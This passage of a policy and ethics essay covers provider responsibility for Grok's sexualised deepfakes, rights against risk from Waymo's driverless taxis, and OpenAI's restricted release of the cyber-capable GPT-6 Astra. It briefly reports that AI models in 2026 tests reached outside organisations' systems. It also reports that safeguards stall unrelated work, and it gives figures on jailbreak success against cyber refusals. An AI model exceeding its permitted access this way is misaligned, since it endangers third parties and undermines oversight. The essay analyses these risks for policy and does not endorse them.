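Grok is more like a print shop than a shop that sells pens, because xAI's system makes the picture a user requests and, on X, also published it. xAI chose which kinds of request its system would carry out, even though nobody there chose to undress any particular woman.

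Three considerations help decide how much a provider must do about misuse: whether it could foresee the misuse, whether it could easily have prevented it, and whether it profits from it. They separate Grok from some more ordinary products:

| Product | Could the provider foresee misuse? | Can it stop individual misuse? | Does it profit from misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Yes, but it is rare | No | Hardly |
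| Photo editor on a home computer | Yes | Hardly | A little |
| Grok on X | Yes | Often, on its own servers | Probably, from some subscriptions |
| App sold for undressing people | Yes, it is the purpose | Yes, by closing | Almost entirely |

Foreseeable misuse is not enough on its own to justify restricting a product, since every knife maker knows that somebody will use a knife to hurt someone. But a provider could hardly have planned a safeguard against misuse it couldn't foresee. xAI had plenty of warning. Entrevue dates the spread of undressing apps to 2017, and Seck and Maier point out that the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before they launch it. After the first few days, xAI could see the misuse directly, because users were posting the results on its own network.

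What matters most is how easily a company can prevent the misuse of its product. A knife maker can prevent stabbings only by making knives useless, whereas a company that runs an image tool on its own servers can check each request and each picture. Reuters still found failures after the January changes, so prevention is not trivial, but failed safeguards are a reason to improve them or withdraw the feature until they work. How much prevention to demand also depends on how severe the harm is. A failure rate that is tolerable for embarrassing pictures would be far too high for help with a catastrophic attack.

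A provider that releases its model for anyone to download has less control because it cannot filter what people do with their own copies. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) warn against endangering open-source AI through overregulation in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*. The EU rules allow for this by basing a provider's duties on what is reasonable for each system and how the provider distributes it. They do not fully exempt open models, and a developer can still build in safeguards before release.

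Profit is the least important of the three, since a free tool that undressed people in images would wrong them just as much. But profit matters to who should pay for safeguards and compensation, and it weakens a company's claim that it cannot afford them. Putting the image tool behind a subscription may have deterred some users and made others easier to identify, but it also meant that those who kept using it were paying X.

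A regulator can require a filter even if the company has done nothing wrong, because the people in the pictures have rights and the company is best placed to protect them. Punishing only the users would usually come too late, after the image exists, and many users are anonymous or live abroad.

### Satire and lawful adult use

City AM reported that Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". It also reported that Sarah Rogers, a US State Department official, compared a possible block on X to Russian policy and said the block was meant to protect women "from bikini images". Her comparison has some force against blocking all of X, which would silence millions of people who had never made a deepfake, but much less against a filter that leaves users free to write whatever they like about the same women.

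Satire is a more difficult case. In July 2025 the American cartoon series *South Park* broadcast a realistic deepfake of President Trump walking naked through a desert. It was political mockery of the most powerful man in the country, who had not consented. The EU ban has no general exception for satire. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, which might exempt this video because Trump's penis had eyes and talked, but satire showing a realistic naked body would not qualify for that exclusion.

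A ban on sexual deepfakes limits satire only slightly. Satirists can still draw a naked president, describe him in words or make a deepfake of him with his clothes on. An exception for public figures would do much more harm, because it would leave women in politics unprotected. Entrevue cites a study that found fifty members of the European Parliament associated with pornographic deepfakes. Many people who make such images would also say they were joking.

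Adults who want erotic pictures of invented people, or of themselves, have a better complaint about the October changes in Britain. Nobody's likeness is used without consent, so the rights of depicted people give no reason to stop them. Dworkin's argument, which he used to defend a right to pornography, protects these adults. If the majority wants to ban pornography because it finds the people who enjoy it disgusting, that is an external preference and should not count. Children's safety does count, but British law generally deals with that by requiring age checks. A company may choose not to offer pornography at all, just as OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, but it can't claim that the rights of deepfake victims required it to do so.

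### Filters, removed features and bans

A filter preserves the most lawful uses, but it works poorly at this scale. If users tried to make 3 million sexualised images in eleven days and a filter stopped 99 per cent of them, 30,000 would still get through. A filter that analyses only the picture also cannot determine whether the person in it consented. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want tools to request consent whenever someone depicts a real person. This would help honest users, but others could falsely claim consent unless the tool checked with the person depicted.

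Removing the ability to sexualise photographs of real people avoids most of this problem, because the system no longer has to judge whether the person depicted consented. X announced roughly this in January. The restriction also prevents some harmless uses, such as trying on swimwear virtually, and it fails if the system doesn't reliably recognise the requests it should refuse. For a general chatbot, this is still the restriction that best matches the wrong, because the person depicted has a right against a particular kind of picture, and users can still do nearly everything else.

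Banning an app is easy to justify if its only purpose is to undress people in images without their consent, since its users lose nothing they were entitled to. Banning Grok should be a last resort. When Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January 2026, people who used it to translate or look things up lost access too. In Britain, a court can order internet providers to block a site only if this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. That test would be easier to meet if a company repeatedly failed to make a narrower measure work.

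Even a justified ban must be enforced to protect people. On the day the EU prohibition took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for acting against them. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta the same day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

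## Driverless taxis and people who never agreed to the risk

A driverless taxi's riders have accepted the risk, but the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers around it have not, so the argument from accepted risk does not apply to them. A sexual deepfake wrongs a particular woman as soon as somebody makes it. It is less clear whether a taxi company wrongs people merely by creating a small chance that one of its cars will hit them, since each car passes thousands of pedestrians and hits almost none.

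### What the crash data show

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and publishes detailed data about it. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares that estimate with the number of injury crashes its cars were in, regardless of who was at fault.

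| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Luck is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, since the usual statistical margin of error on Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes extends only to about 14. Waymo raises the human figures because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the pedestrian benchmark would be about 63, still nine times Waymo's count.

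Much less is known about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would probably have had only about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. The company says it has not driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent study called *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts crashes that a driver would normally have to report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher,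 but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's rivals because only Waymo had published enough mileage data. Carrier Management (2026) reports 50 such crashes for Cruise, whose robotaxi service General Motors has since closed, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. Nobody can judge either safety record from these counts without knowing how far the cars drove.

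Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids this problem by comparing the kinds of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The ratio was similar without the largest operator, but very uncertain because so few crashes remained. Jang also found that about half the driverless cars that crashed were empty, which explains roughly 42 per cent of the apparent difference in injuries. It cannot explain the results in the table, because whether a car is empty makes no difference to a pedestrian's safety.

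The average human driver may also be the wrong comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Streetsblog (2026) calls that standard far too low. By contrast, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Pedestrians could reasonably want a higher standard than the average driver, but they would not be safer if a ban replaced driverless cars with average drivers.

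### School buses and the power to stop a fleet

A good average safety record can hide a specific fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and in 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Atlanta and Austin. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that October, and Waymo recalled its software in December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

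At least one failure involved human error. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a schoolgirl in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, after she got out of a car and hurried across the road between two vehicles. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that Waymo claims its car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. The claim may well be true, but it seems to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 miles an hour outside a school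 at drop-off time.

NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, though companies usually recall vehicles voluntarily. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is investigating the Santa Monica crash and the Austin bus incident, can only make recommendations. State agencies can act faster because they issue permits. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

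Cities usually have much less power. Texas has barred them from regulating automated cars since 2017. San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder asked California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. A pedestrian who objects to the taxis can sue after a crash but has no practical way to refuse the risk beforehand.

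### The right against risk and the paralysis problem

Steigleder imagines a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at another man and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so the gunman has done no physical harm, and the other man may not even have noticed. But the gunman still seems to have wronged him.

Philosophers differ on why it wrongs people to put them at risk without their consent. Claire Finkelstein argues that being at risk makes a person worse off, even if nothing happens. John Oberdiek argues that it takes away safe options, as hidden traps in a field would. Steigleder objects that roadworks also take away options, yet nobody has a right against a hole in the pavement that is well marked and easy to walk round. He instead derives a right against risk from the right not to be harmed. If people must not injure someone, they also need a good reason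 to do anything that, as far as they can reasonably tell, might injure that person.

The words "a good reason" are essential because a right against every risk would forbid almost everything people do, including much of what they do to help each other. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Such a right would forbid driving to work, for example, or leaving a rake on a path, because either might kill a cyclist.

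An invented city makes the possible solutions easier to compare. It has a million residents, all of whom walk, and 100,000 of them also ride taxis regularly. Driverless taxis would replace human-driven ones, with these effects:

| | Human-driven taxis | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Rider deaths a year | 10 | 1 |
| Pedestrian deaths a year | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

Each resident's yearly risk of being killed as a pedestrian rises by 2 in a million. A regular rider's risk of dying in a taxi falls by 90 in a million, so riders gain far more than they lose, but the other 900,000 residents bear the added risk without any benefit. A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid driverless taxis, but also human-driven ones, which already kill five pedestrians a year.

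### Thresholds and weaker rights

One solution is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain probability. The city might decide, for example, that no company may add more than 1 in a million to anyone's yearly risk of death. The driverless taxis would exceed the limit. But if three companies each ran a third of the fleet, each would add less than 1 in a million, and all three could operate even though pedestrians would be in the same danger.

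Measuring the risk of each trip makes the problem worse. If the riders take ten million trips a year, a single trip adds about 2 in ten trillion to the average pedestrian's risk. Any threshold low enough to prohibit such a trip would also prohibit driving to the shops. If the city instead adds up all the risks a person faces, it has to decide which company or driver must stop once the total is too high.

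Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can give an adequate account of the threshold. Thomson also thought any threshold would be vague. Vagueness alone doesn't rule out a threshold, since the law sets speed limits even though 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than 30. The case of the three companies is a more serious difficulty, because under the threshold they have different permissions for the same danger.

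With a threshold, spreading a risk over more people can also stop it from violating anyone's rights, as Dennis McKerlie pointed out. If the two extra deaths came from a neighbourhood of 10,000 people, each resident's risk would rise by 200 in a million, and the right would probably protect them. If the same two deaths were spread over the whole city, they might violate nobody's rights. Sharing a risk does seem fairer than concentrating it on one neighbourhood, but the number of deaths stays the same.

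David McCarthy proposes that people have a right against every risk, but that the right is weaker when the harm is less likely. Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* explains that this avoids forbidding almost every action, because more important goals can override a weak right. The right against a 2-in-a-million chance of death is very weak, so saving nine riders would probably override it. But a commuter who drives to work would still infringe the rights of everyone on the route. If each infringement created a duty to compensate, as some rights theorists hold, commuters would owe tiny sums to thousands of strangers. Holm thinks this approach also faces significant practical problems.

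The Stockholm project suggests that the strength of the right should depend on how much each person minds the risk. This respects very cautious pedestrians, but a taxi company cannot ask everyone its cars pass how much they mind.

### Prohibition or compensation

Nozick considered two responses to risky activities. A community could prohibit them, or it could permit them and make those responsible compensate anyone they harm. He was not fully satisfied with either.

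If the city bans driverless taxis, nine more riders will die each year. Nozick thought a community that bars someone with epilepsy from driving owes that person compensation for the disadvantage, because the person might never have hurt anyone. By the same reasoning, the pedestrians might owe the riders compensation for taking away a safer taxi, though it would be strange to demand this of people who only want to cross the road safely.

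Permitting the taxis but requiring compensation looks more attractive. Suppose a court values a life at $10 million. The two extra deaths would cost the company $20 million a year, or $200 for each regular rider, and many riders would pay that for a much safer journey. Having to pay compensation would also give the company a reason to prevent crashes. This works only if the company or its insurer can pay, and they may be unable to pay for the largest harms from AI.

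But a pedestrian who is killed cannot be compensated; only the family can. Nozick also worried about fear. People who know that a company may injure them and pay afterwards may be afraid every time they go out, and those who are never injured receive nothing for their fear. Nor can payment be all that matters, because then a wealthy company could treat a pedestrian's life as a running cost, and the gunman with the pistol would have acted rightly if he had good insurance.

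### Risks that a driver can control

Steigleder proposes two principles. The first is that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of significant harm without sufficient reason. The second is that people have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, because forbidding all such actions would restrict people's freedom too much.

Steigleder therefore divides risks into two kinds. People may generally impose what he calls F-risks, or risks to freedom. These include risks of minor or fully compensable harm, such as drinking coffee over a borrowed book that is easy to replace. They also include some deadly risks to individuals, if the person imposing them has enough control to be confident that nothing will happen. For example, a driver who pays attention and follows the rules can, in principle, avoid killing any pedestrian who also follows them. A careless driver imposes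 a W-risk, or risk to well-being. Imposing W-risks is wrong unless there is a sufficient reason, such as the informed consent of those at risk.

Steigleder's test explains why careful driving is permissible and playing with a pistol is not, but it is harder to apply to a fleet. The taxi company can be almost certain that its car will not kill a pedestrian on any one trip, but it can also be almost certain that some of its cars will kill pedestrians over a year. The result of the test therefore differs depending on whether it is applied to each trip or to a year of those same trips.

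Treating the fleet as a whole seems better, because one company designs all the cars and one fault can affect them all. Thubron reports that groups of Waymo taxis stopped at intersections across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Thousands of human drivers rarely make the same mistake at once. Steigleder also treats any risk to a great many people at once as a W-risk, even if it appears controllable, and a faulty software update to a large fleet could create such a risk.

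If the taxis in the invented city impose a W-risk, the company needs a sufficient reason for imposing it. The pedestrians have not consented. Steigleder allows a more important right to take priority over a less important one, but here both groups have their lives at stake, and he denies that anyone may sacrifice one person to save a larger number. Saving the nine lives is therefore probably not a sufficient reason on his view, at least while the company can still take affordable precautions.

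Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), argues that the difficulty comes from measuring risk by probability. Suppose a machine draws a number from one to a million whenever someone walks past, and shoots that person if the number is 417. A careful driver may be just as likely to kill someone, but that death would need an explanation, such as a burst tyre or a hidden patch of ice. A death caused by the machine would need no such explanation, because drawing 417 is as normal as drawing any other number. On Smith's approach, people have a right against harms that could happen without anything abnormal, so the machine violates their rights and the careful driver does not.

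The cause of a driverless taxi crash therefore matters a great deal. If a sensor breaks without warning and the car hits someone, that is abnormal. But if software that is working as usual sometimes fails to recognise a person in dark clothes, the failure is more like drawing 417. The school bus incidents are also hard to call abnormal if they kept happening after the repair.

Smith's view accounts for something that probability leaves out, but on its own it would be a poor guide for the city. Under it, sensor failures that killed seven pedestrians a year would be acceptable, while a design flaw that killed one would violate everyone's rights. A defender could reply that failures stop being abnormal once they happen often enough, but the city would then need another threshold for how often is too often.

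### A fair exchange of risks

Under Hansson's alternative test, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers put each other at risk, and each gains from being able to drive. People who never drive still benefit when a van delivers their food.

Steigleder objects that a direct exchange leaves out pedestrians and cyclists who do not drive. A wider exchange might include them, but then it is hard to tell whether the risks balance. The 900,000 people in the invented city who never take taxis have the same complaint, because they face slightly more danger so that others can travel more safely, and they get nothing obvious in return.

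The city could compensate pedestrians by charging each regular rider $200 a year, which would raise $20 million for safer crossings and better street lighting. If these improvements were spread across the city and saved at least two pedestrians a year, nobody would be in more danger than before. This is better than paying the families of two people who have died, and it does not require every resident to start using taxis. A general benefit, such as lower taxes, would be less convincing because pedestrians would still be less safe than before.

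### Complaints before and after the crash

According to contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a rule is justified only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Each person's objection counts separately, so a million people's mild headaches cannot outweigh one person's agony. But contractualists disagree about how to measure an objection to a risk. Ex ante contractualists look at the risk a person faced beforehand, while ex post contractualists look at the harm somebody ends up suffering, even if nobody knew in advance who it would be.

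Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first will save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. About 1,000 children will die if the government chooses the second vaccine, and an ex post contractualist has to compare their deaths with paralysed legs, which favours the first. But a loving parent would probably choose the second, because it is the better gamble for their own child. Frick thinks the government can justify the same choice to every child.

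This reasoning could permit too much. For example, everyone might benefit, before the draw, from a lottery that selects a few people for deadly medical experiments. Frick answers that an action must be justifiable at every stage. Once the lottery has picked someone, the researchers would have to force a known person to die, and that person could reasonably object. A taxi company never has to decide to run over a particular pedestrian, so its taxis pass this test.

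In the invented city, the ex ante view favours driverless taxis. They reduce a regular rider's risk by 90 in a million, or 88 after subtracting the extra risk they pose to the rider on foot. They increase the risk to a resident who never rides by only 2 in a million, so the rider has a much stronger objection to a ban than the resident has to allowing the taxis.

However, this result depends on how many people share the benefit. If the taxis served five million visitors a year, saving the same nine lives would mean reducing each visitor's risk by only 1.8 in a million. The pedestrian's objection would then be slightly stronger than each visitor's, and the city would have to ban the taxis, even though the number of lives saved and lost would be the same. It is hard to see why nine deaths should matter less because more people shared the risk.

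The ex post view also favours the taxis, for a different reason. A pedestrian who dies under the new system has as strong an objection as a rider who would have died under the old one. When individual objections are equally strong, many contractualists count them, so they prefer eight deaths to fifteen. But if driverless taxis saved no riders and only made journeys cheaper, one additional pedestrian death would outweigh any number of cheaper journeys. Ex post contractualism therefore faces a version of the paralysis problem too, because the same reasoning would forbid most ordinary taxis and food deliveries, which also eventually kill someone.

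The two views also differ on what the company owes its victims. At $10 million per life, a 2-in-a-million chance of death has a price of $20. The company could pay $20 to each of the million residents at the start of each year, and nothing after a crash. Or it could pay $10 million to each of two bereaved families. Both plans cost $20 million. If only the risk matters, residents have no remaining objection under the first plan, and the company owes nothing more to a widow who asks for help after a crash.

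*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* calls this the callousness objection and considers it a strong reason to prefer the ex post view. An ex ante contractualist could answer that most people would choose insurance over $20. That is probably true for serious injuries, when the victim needs the money, but less clear for death, because someone with no family might sensibly take the $20. Even where the answer works, it justifies the payment by what the victim would have preferred beforehand, when the more natural reason is that one of the company's cars has killed somebody.

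The company could not pay only for the two extra deaths, because nobody would know which two of the seven deaths were extra. The new cars might even have saved all five people human drivers would have killed and killed seven different people. Sharing the $20 million among the seven families would give each about $2.9 million.

### When pedestrians gain too

Now suppose that driverless taxis reduce pedestrian deaths from five to two instead of raising them to seven. Rider deaths still fall from ten to one, so total deaths fall from fifteen to three. Each resident's risk as a pedestrian falls by 3 in a million. Most of the views now agree:

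| View | Pedestrian deaths rise from 5 to 7 | Pedestrian deaths fall from 5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right against every risk | Forbids the taxis | Still forbids them |
| Probability threshold | Depends on the limit and how the city measures it | Permits them if human-driven taxis met the limit |
| McCarthy's weaker right | Probably permits them | Permits them |
| Nozick's compensation | Permits them if the company pays | The same, with less to pay |
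| Steigleder | Probably forbids them | Probably permits them, with precautions |
| Smith | Depends on how crashes happen | The same |
| Hansson | Forbids them unless non-riders gain something | Permits them |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permits them | Permits them |
| Ex post contractualism | Permits them | Permits them |

Steigleder's answer probably changes, because he accepts a general preference for the lesser risk and banning the taxis would now leave pedestrians in more danger. Smith's answer stays the same, because a lower number of deaths does not show whether those deaths are normal. This is awkward for Smith's view, at least if the view is supposed to decide whether the city should replace its taxis.

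The evidence on Waymo is much closer to these figures than to the first set, although it covers injuries, not deaths. Pedestrians and cyclists seem safer near a Waymo taxi than near an average human driver, so on most of these views they have no good objection to replacing human-driven taxis with Waymo's on the streets where Waymo has been tested. The evidence does not cover snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities, or companies that have not published their mileage.

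Even a large average improvement can leave some pedestrians worse off. Suppose the city has 10,000 wheelchair users, and the software recognises them less reliably than other people. Their yearly risk might rise from 5 to 20 in a million. That would add only about one death every seven years, which would hardly show in the city's totals. But each wheelchair user would face four times the danger, and could fairly ask why the company had not trained its software better. Regulators would notice the problem only if they had separate results for such groups.

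Waymo's low injury rate does not excuse it for letting its cars pass stopped school buses if it can prevent this at reasonable cost, just as a surgeon with an above-average survival rate must still wash her hands. The children have a strong claim to that precaution even if Waymo's cars make them safer overall. NHTSA can enforce the claim without taking the whole fleet off the road, by requiring a repair or by keeping the cars away from bus stops at certain hours.

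Fielder's proposed vote would address a different complaint, that the people at risk have no say. A pedestrian whom the taxis make safer may still dislike being subject to a company's decisions. But a majority cannot consent for everyone else, whichever way it votes. If residents banned taxis that made walking safer, some of the people who died as a result would have voted against the ban.

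## The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra and other models with dangerous cyber skills

A Waymo taxi could hit a pedestrian by accident, but somebody may use an AI model that is good at breaking into computers to harm strangers on purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it withheld the model's strongest hacking functions from most paying customers.

Many of those customers would have accepted the risks of an unrestricted Astra. But if one of them used it to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients whose operations the hospital had to cancel would be third parties, like the pedestrians near a driverless taxi. A model can also endanger outsiders before any user has agreed to anything. During tests in 2026, AI companies' models reached the systems of outside organisations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's models did so.

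### What the Critical level means

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. A model also reaches this level if it can invent and carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

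On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. It also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

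A model with the Critical label can still be released, but it needs stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these apply even when only OpenAI's own staff use the model. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, added safeguards and then decided they were good enough, based on a standard it had set and tests it had mostly run itself.

### Who may use which version

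The public version of Astra can check code for weaknesses and write fixes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the model refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw lets an attacker in. Honest security workers also write these programs, often because a software maker won't take a flaw seriously without one. The model refuses a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI flags as high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

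Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop work unrelated to hacking, especially long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

Customers who want more have to apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes many of the automatic blocks on ordinary defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the tier matters. In August the company measured how often its earlier models completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws together:

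| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue hardly differed from ordinary access for the most dangerous requests. Applicants must prove their identity, declare that their work is lawful and accept monitoring.

The Hacker News (2026) lists Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM and PwC among the first companies to receive GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra's advanced functions went first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that by November the company had also given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

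On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, but that OpenAI planned to include all approved Red customers within weeks. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, independently rated as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a cost of $1.2 million for the Linux work, or about $1,300 per flaw, which would be very cheap for defenders and criminals alike.

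Anthropic had been stricter in April. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not offer it to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies, the Linux Foundation and several dozen other organisations that build or maintain important software.

Anthropic's approach is safer if filters are unreliable, because someone without access to a model cannot trick it. But it denies the model to a translator or a chemist who would never ask it to attack anything. OpenAI's approach takes little away from those users but relies much more on the model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

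### Harm that somebody intends

As with Grok, a provider that can foresee and prevent misuse shares some of the responsibility for it. Here, though, deliberate attackers make the size of the risk very hard to estimate, because they search for the exact conditions in which a system fails and share what they find. Waymo's driving record is a decent guide to its future crashes because pedestrians don't search for such conditions.

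If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The true figure could be far lower, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. It could also be higher for a skilled attacker, because the attempts are not independent and a trick that works once may work again.

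The possible harm is also much larger. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released a destructive program, NotPetya, in Ukraine. It spread around the world, stopped much of the shipping company Maersk's business and damaged the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya relied partly on a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost, so giving dangerous tools only to trustworthy organisations does not fully prevent their misuse. Daybreak is somewhat safer in this respect because the models stay on OpenAI's servers, so a careless customer could leak an exploit but not the model that wrote it.

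A filter that misses one request in a thousand might be tolerable if each failure caused modest harm, but it is not obviously tolerable if a single failure could cause an attack like NotPetya. On Steigleder's view, a risk to a great many people at once always needs a sufficient reason, even if it appears controllable, and the convenience of ordinary subscribers is not a sufficient reason.

### When the loss is larger than the company

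A less restrictive solution would be to let OpenAI sell the full model under strict liability. OpenAI would then have to pay for any harm the model caused, even if the company had been careful. Like the compensation scheme that Nozick considered, this would leave willing customers free to buy the model.

Liability works only if the company can pay. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets would earn an extra $3 billion a year by selling its strongest hacking functions to everyone, but doing so would create a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that causes $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, more than three times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 2 per cent of $20 billion, or $0.4 billion a year.

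Compulsory insurance changes the calculation, depending on how much cover the law demands. The table assumes that insurers charge exactly the expected cost of the claims, pay first and leave the company to pay the rest as far as it can:

| Rule | Company's expected yearly cost | Profit after that cost | Paid to victims after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $0.4 billion | $2.6 billion | $20 billion |
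| With $50 billion of insurance | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $70 billion |
| With $500 billion of insurance | $10 billion | −$7 billion | $500 billion |

Under the first two rules, the company sells the functions, and victims receive 4 or 14 per cent of their losses. Strict liability alone would stop the sale only if the company had more than $150 billion to lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell, who showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. A high share price does not help much, because the shares would probably collapse when the victims needed the money.

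Only full insurance gives the right result, and probably no one would sell it. An insurer can price car crashes because there are many of them and they are mostly independent. But a flaw in widely used software could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously disrupt a country. If no insurer will offer the cover the law requires, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban, because the company cannot lawfully sell the product.

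That might be a reasonable way to reach a ban. Insurers risk their own money, so they have a strong reason to examine the safeguards, and they might agree to cover a restricted version. But victims would still have to prove that the attacker used this model rather than another, which could be nearly impossible if the attacker is anonymous.

Since 1957, the United States has both required insurance for nuclear power and restricted it. Operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund, which together could now pay about $16 billion after an accident. They also need a licence, because lawmakers did not treat the insurance as a substitute for safety rules. The same combination makes sense for AI models. Liability works for the many smaller losses that a company can pay for, but losses as large as those in the example call for restricting the model beforehand.

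### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Lawmakers have to decide how large a danger must be before the state may intervene. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law mostly requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious incidents. It doesn't give California the power to stop a release.

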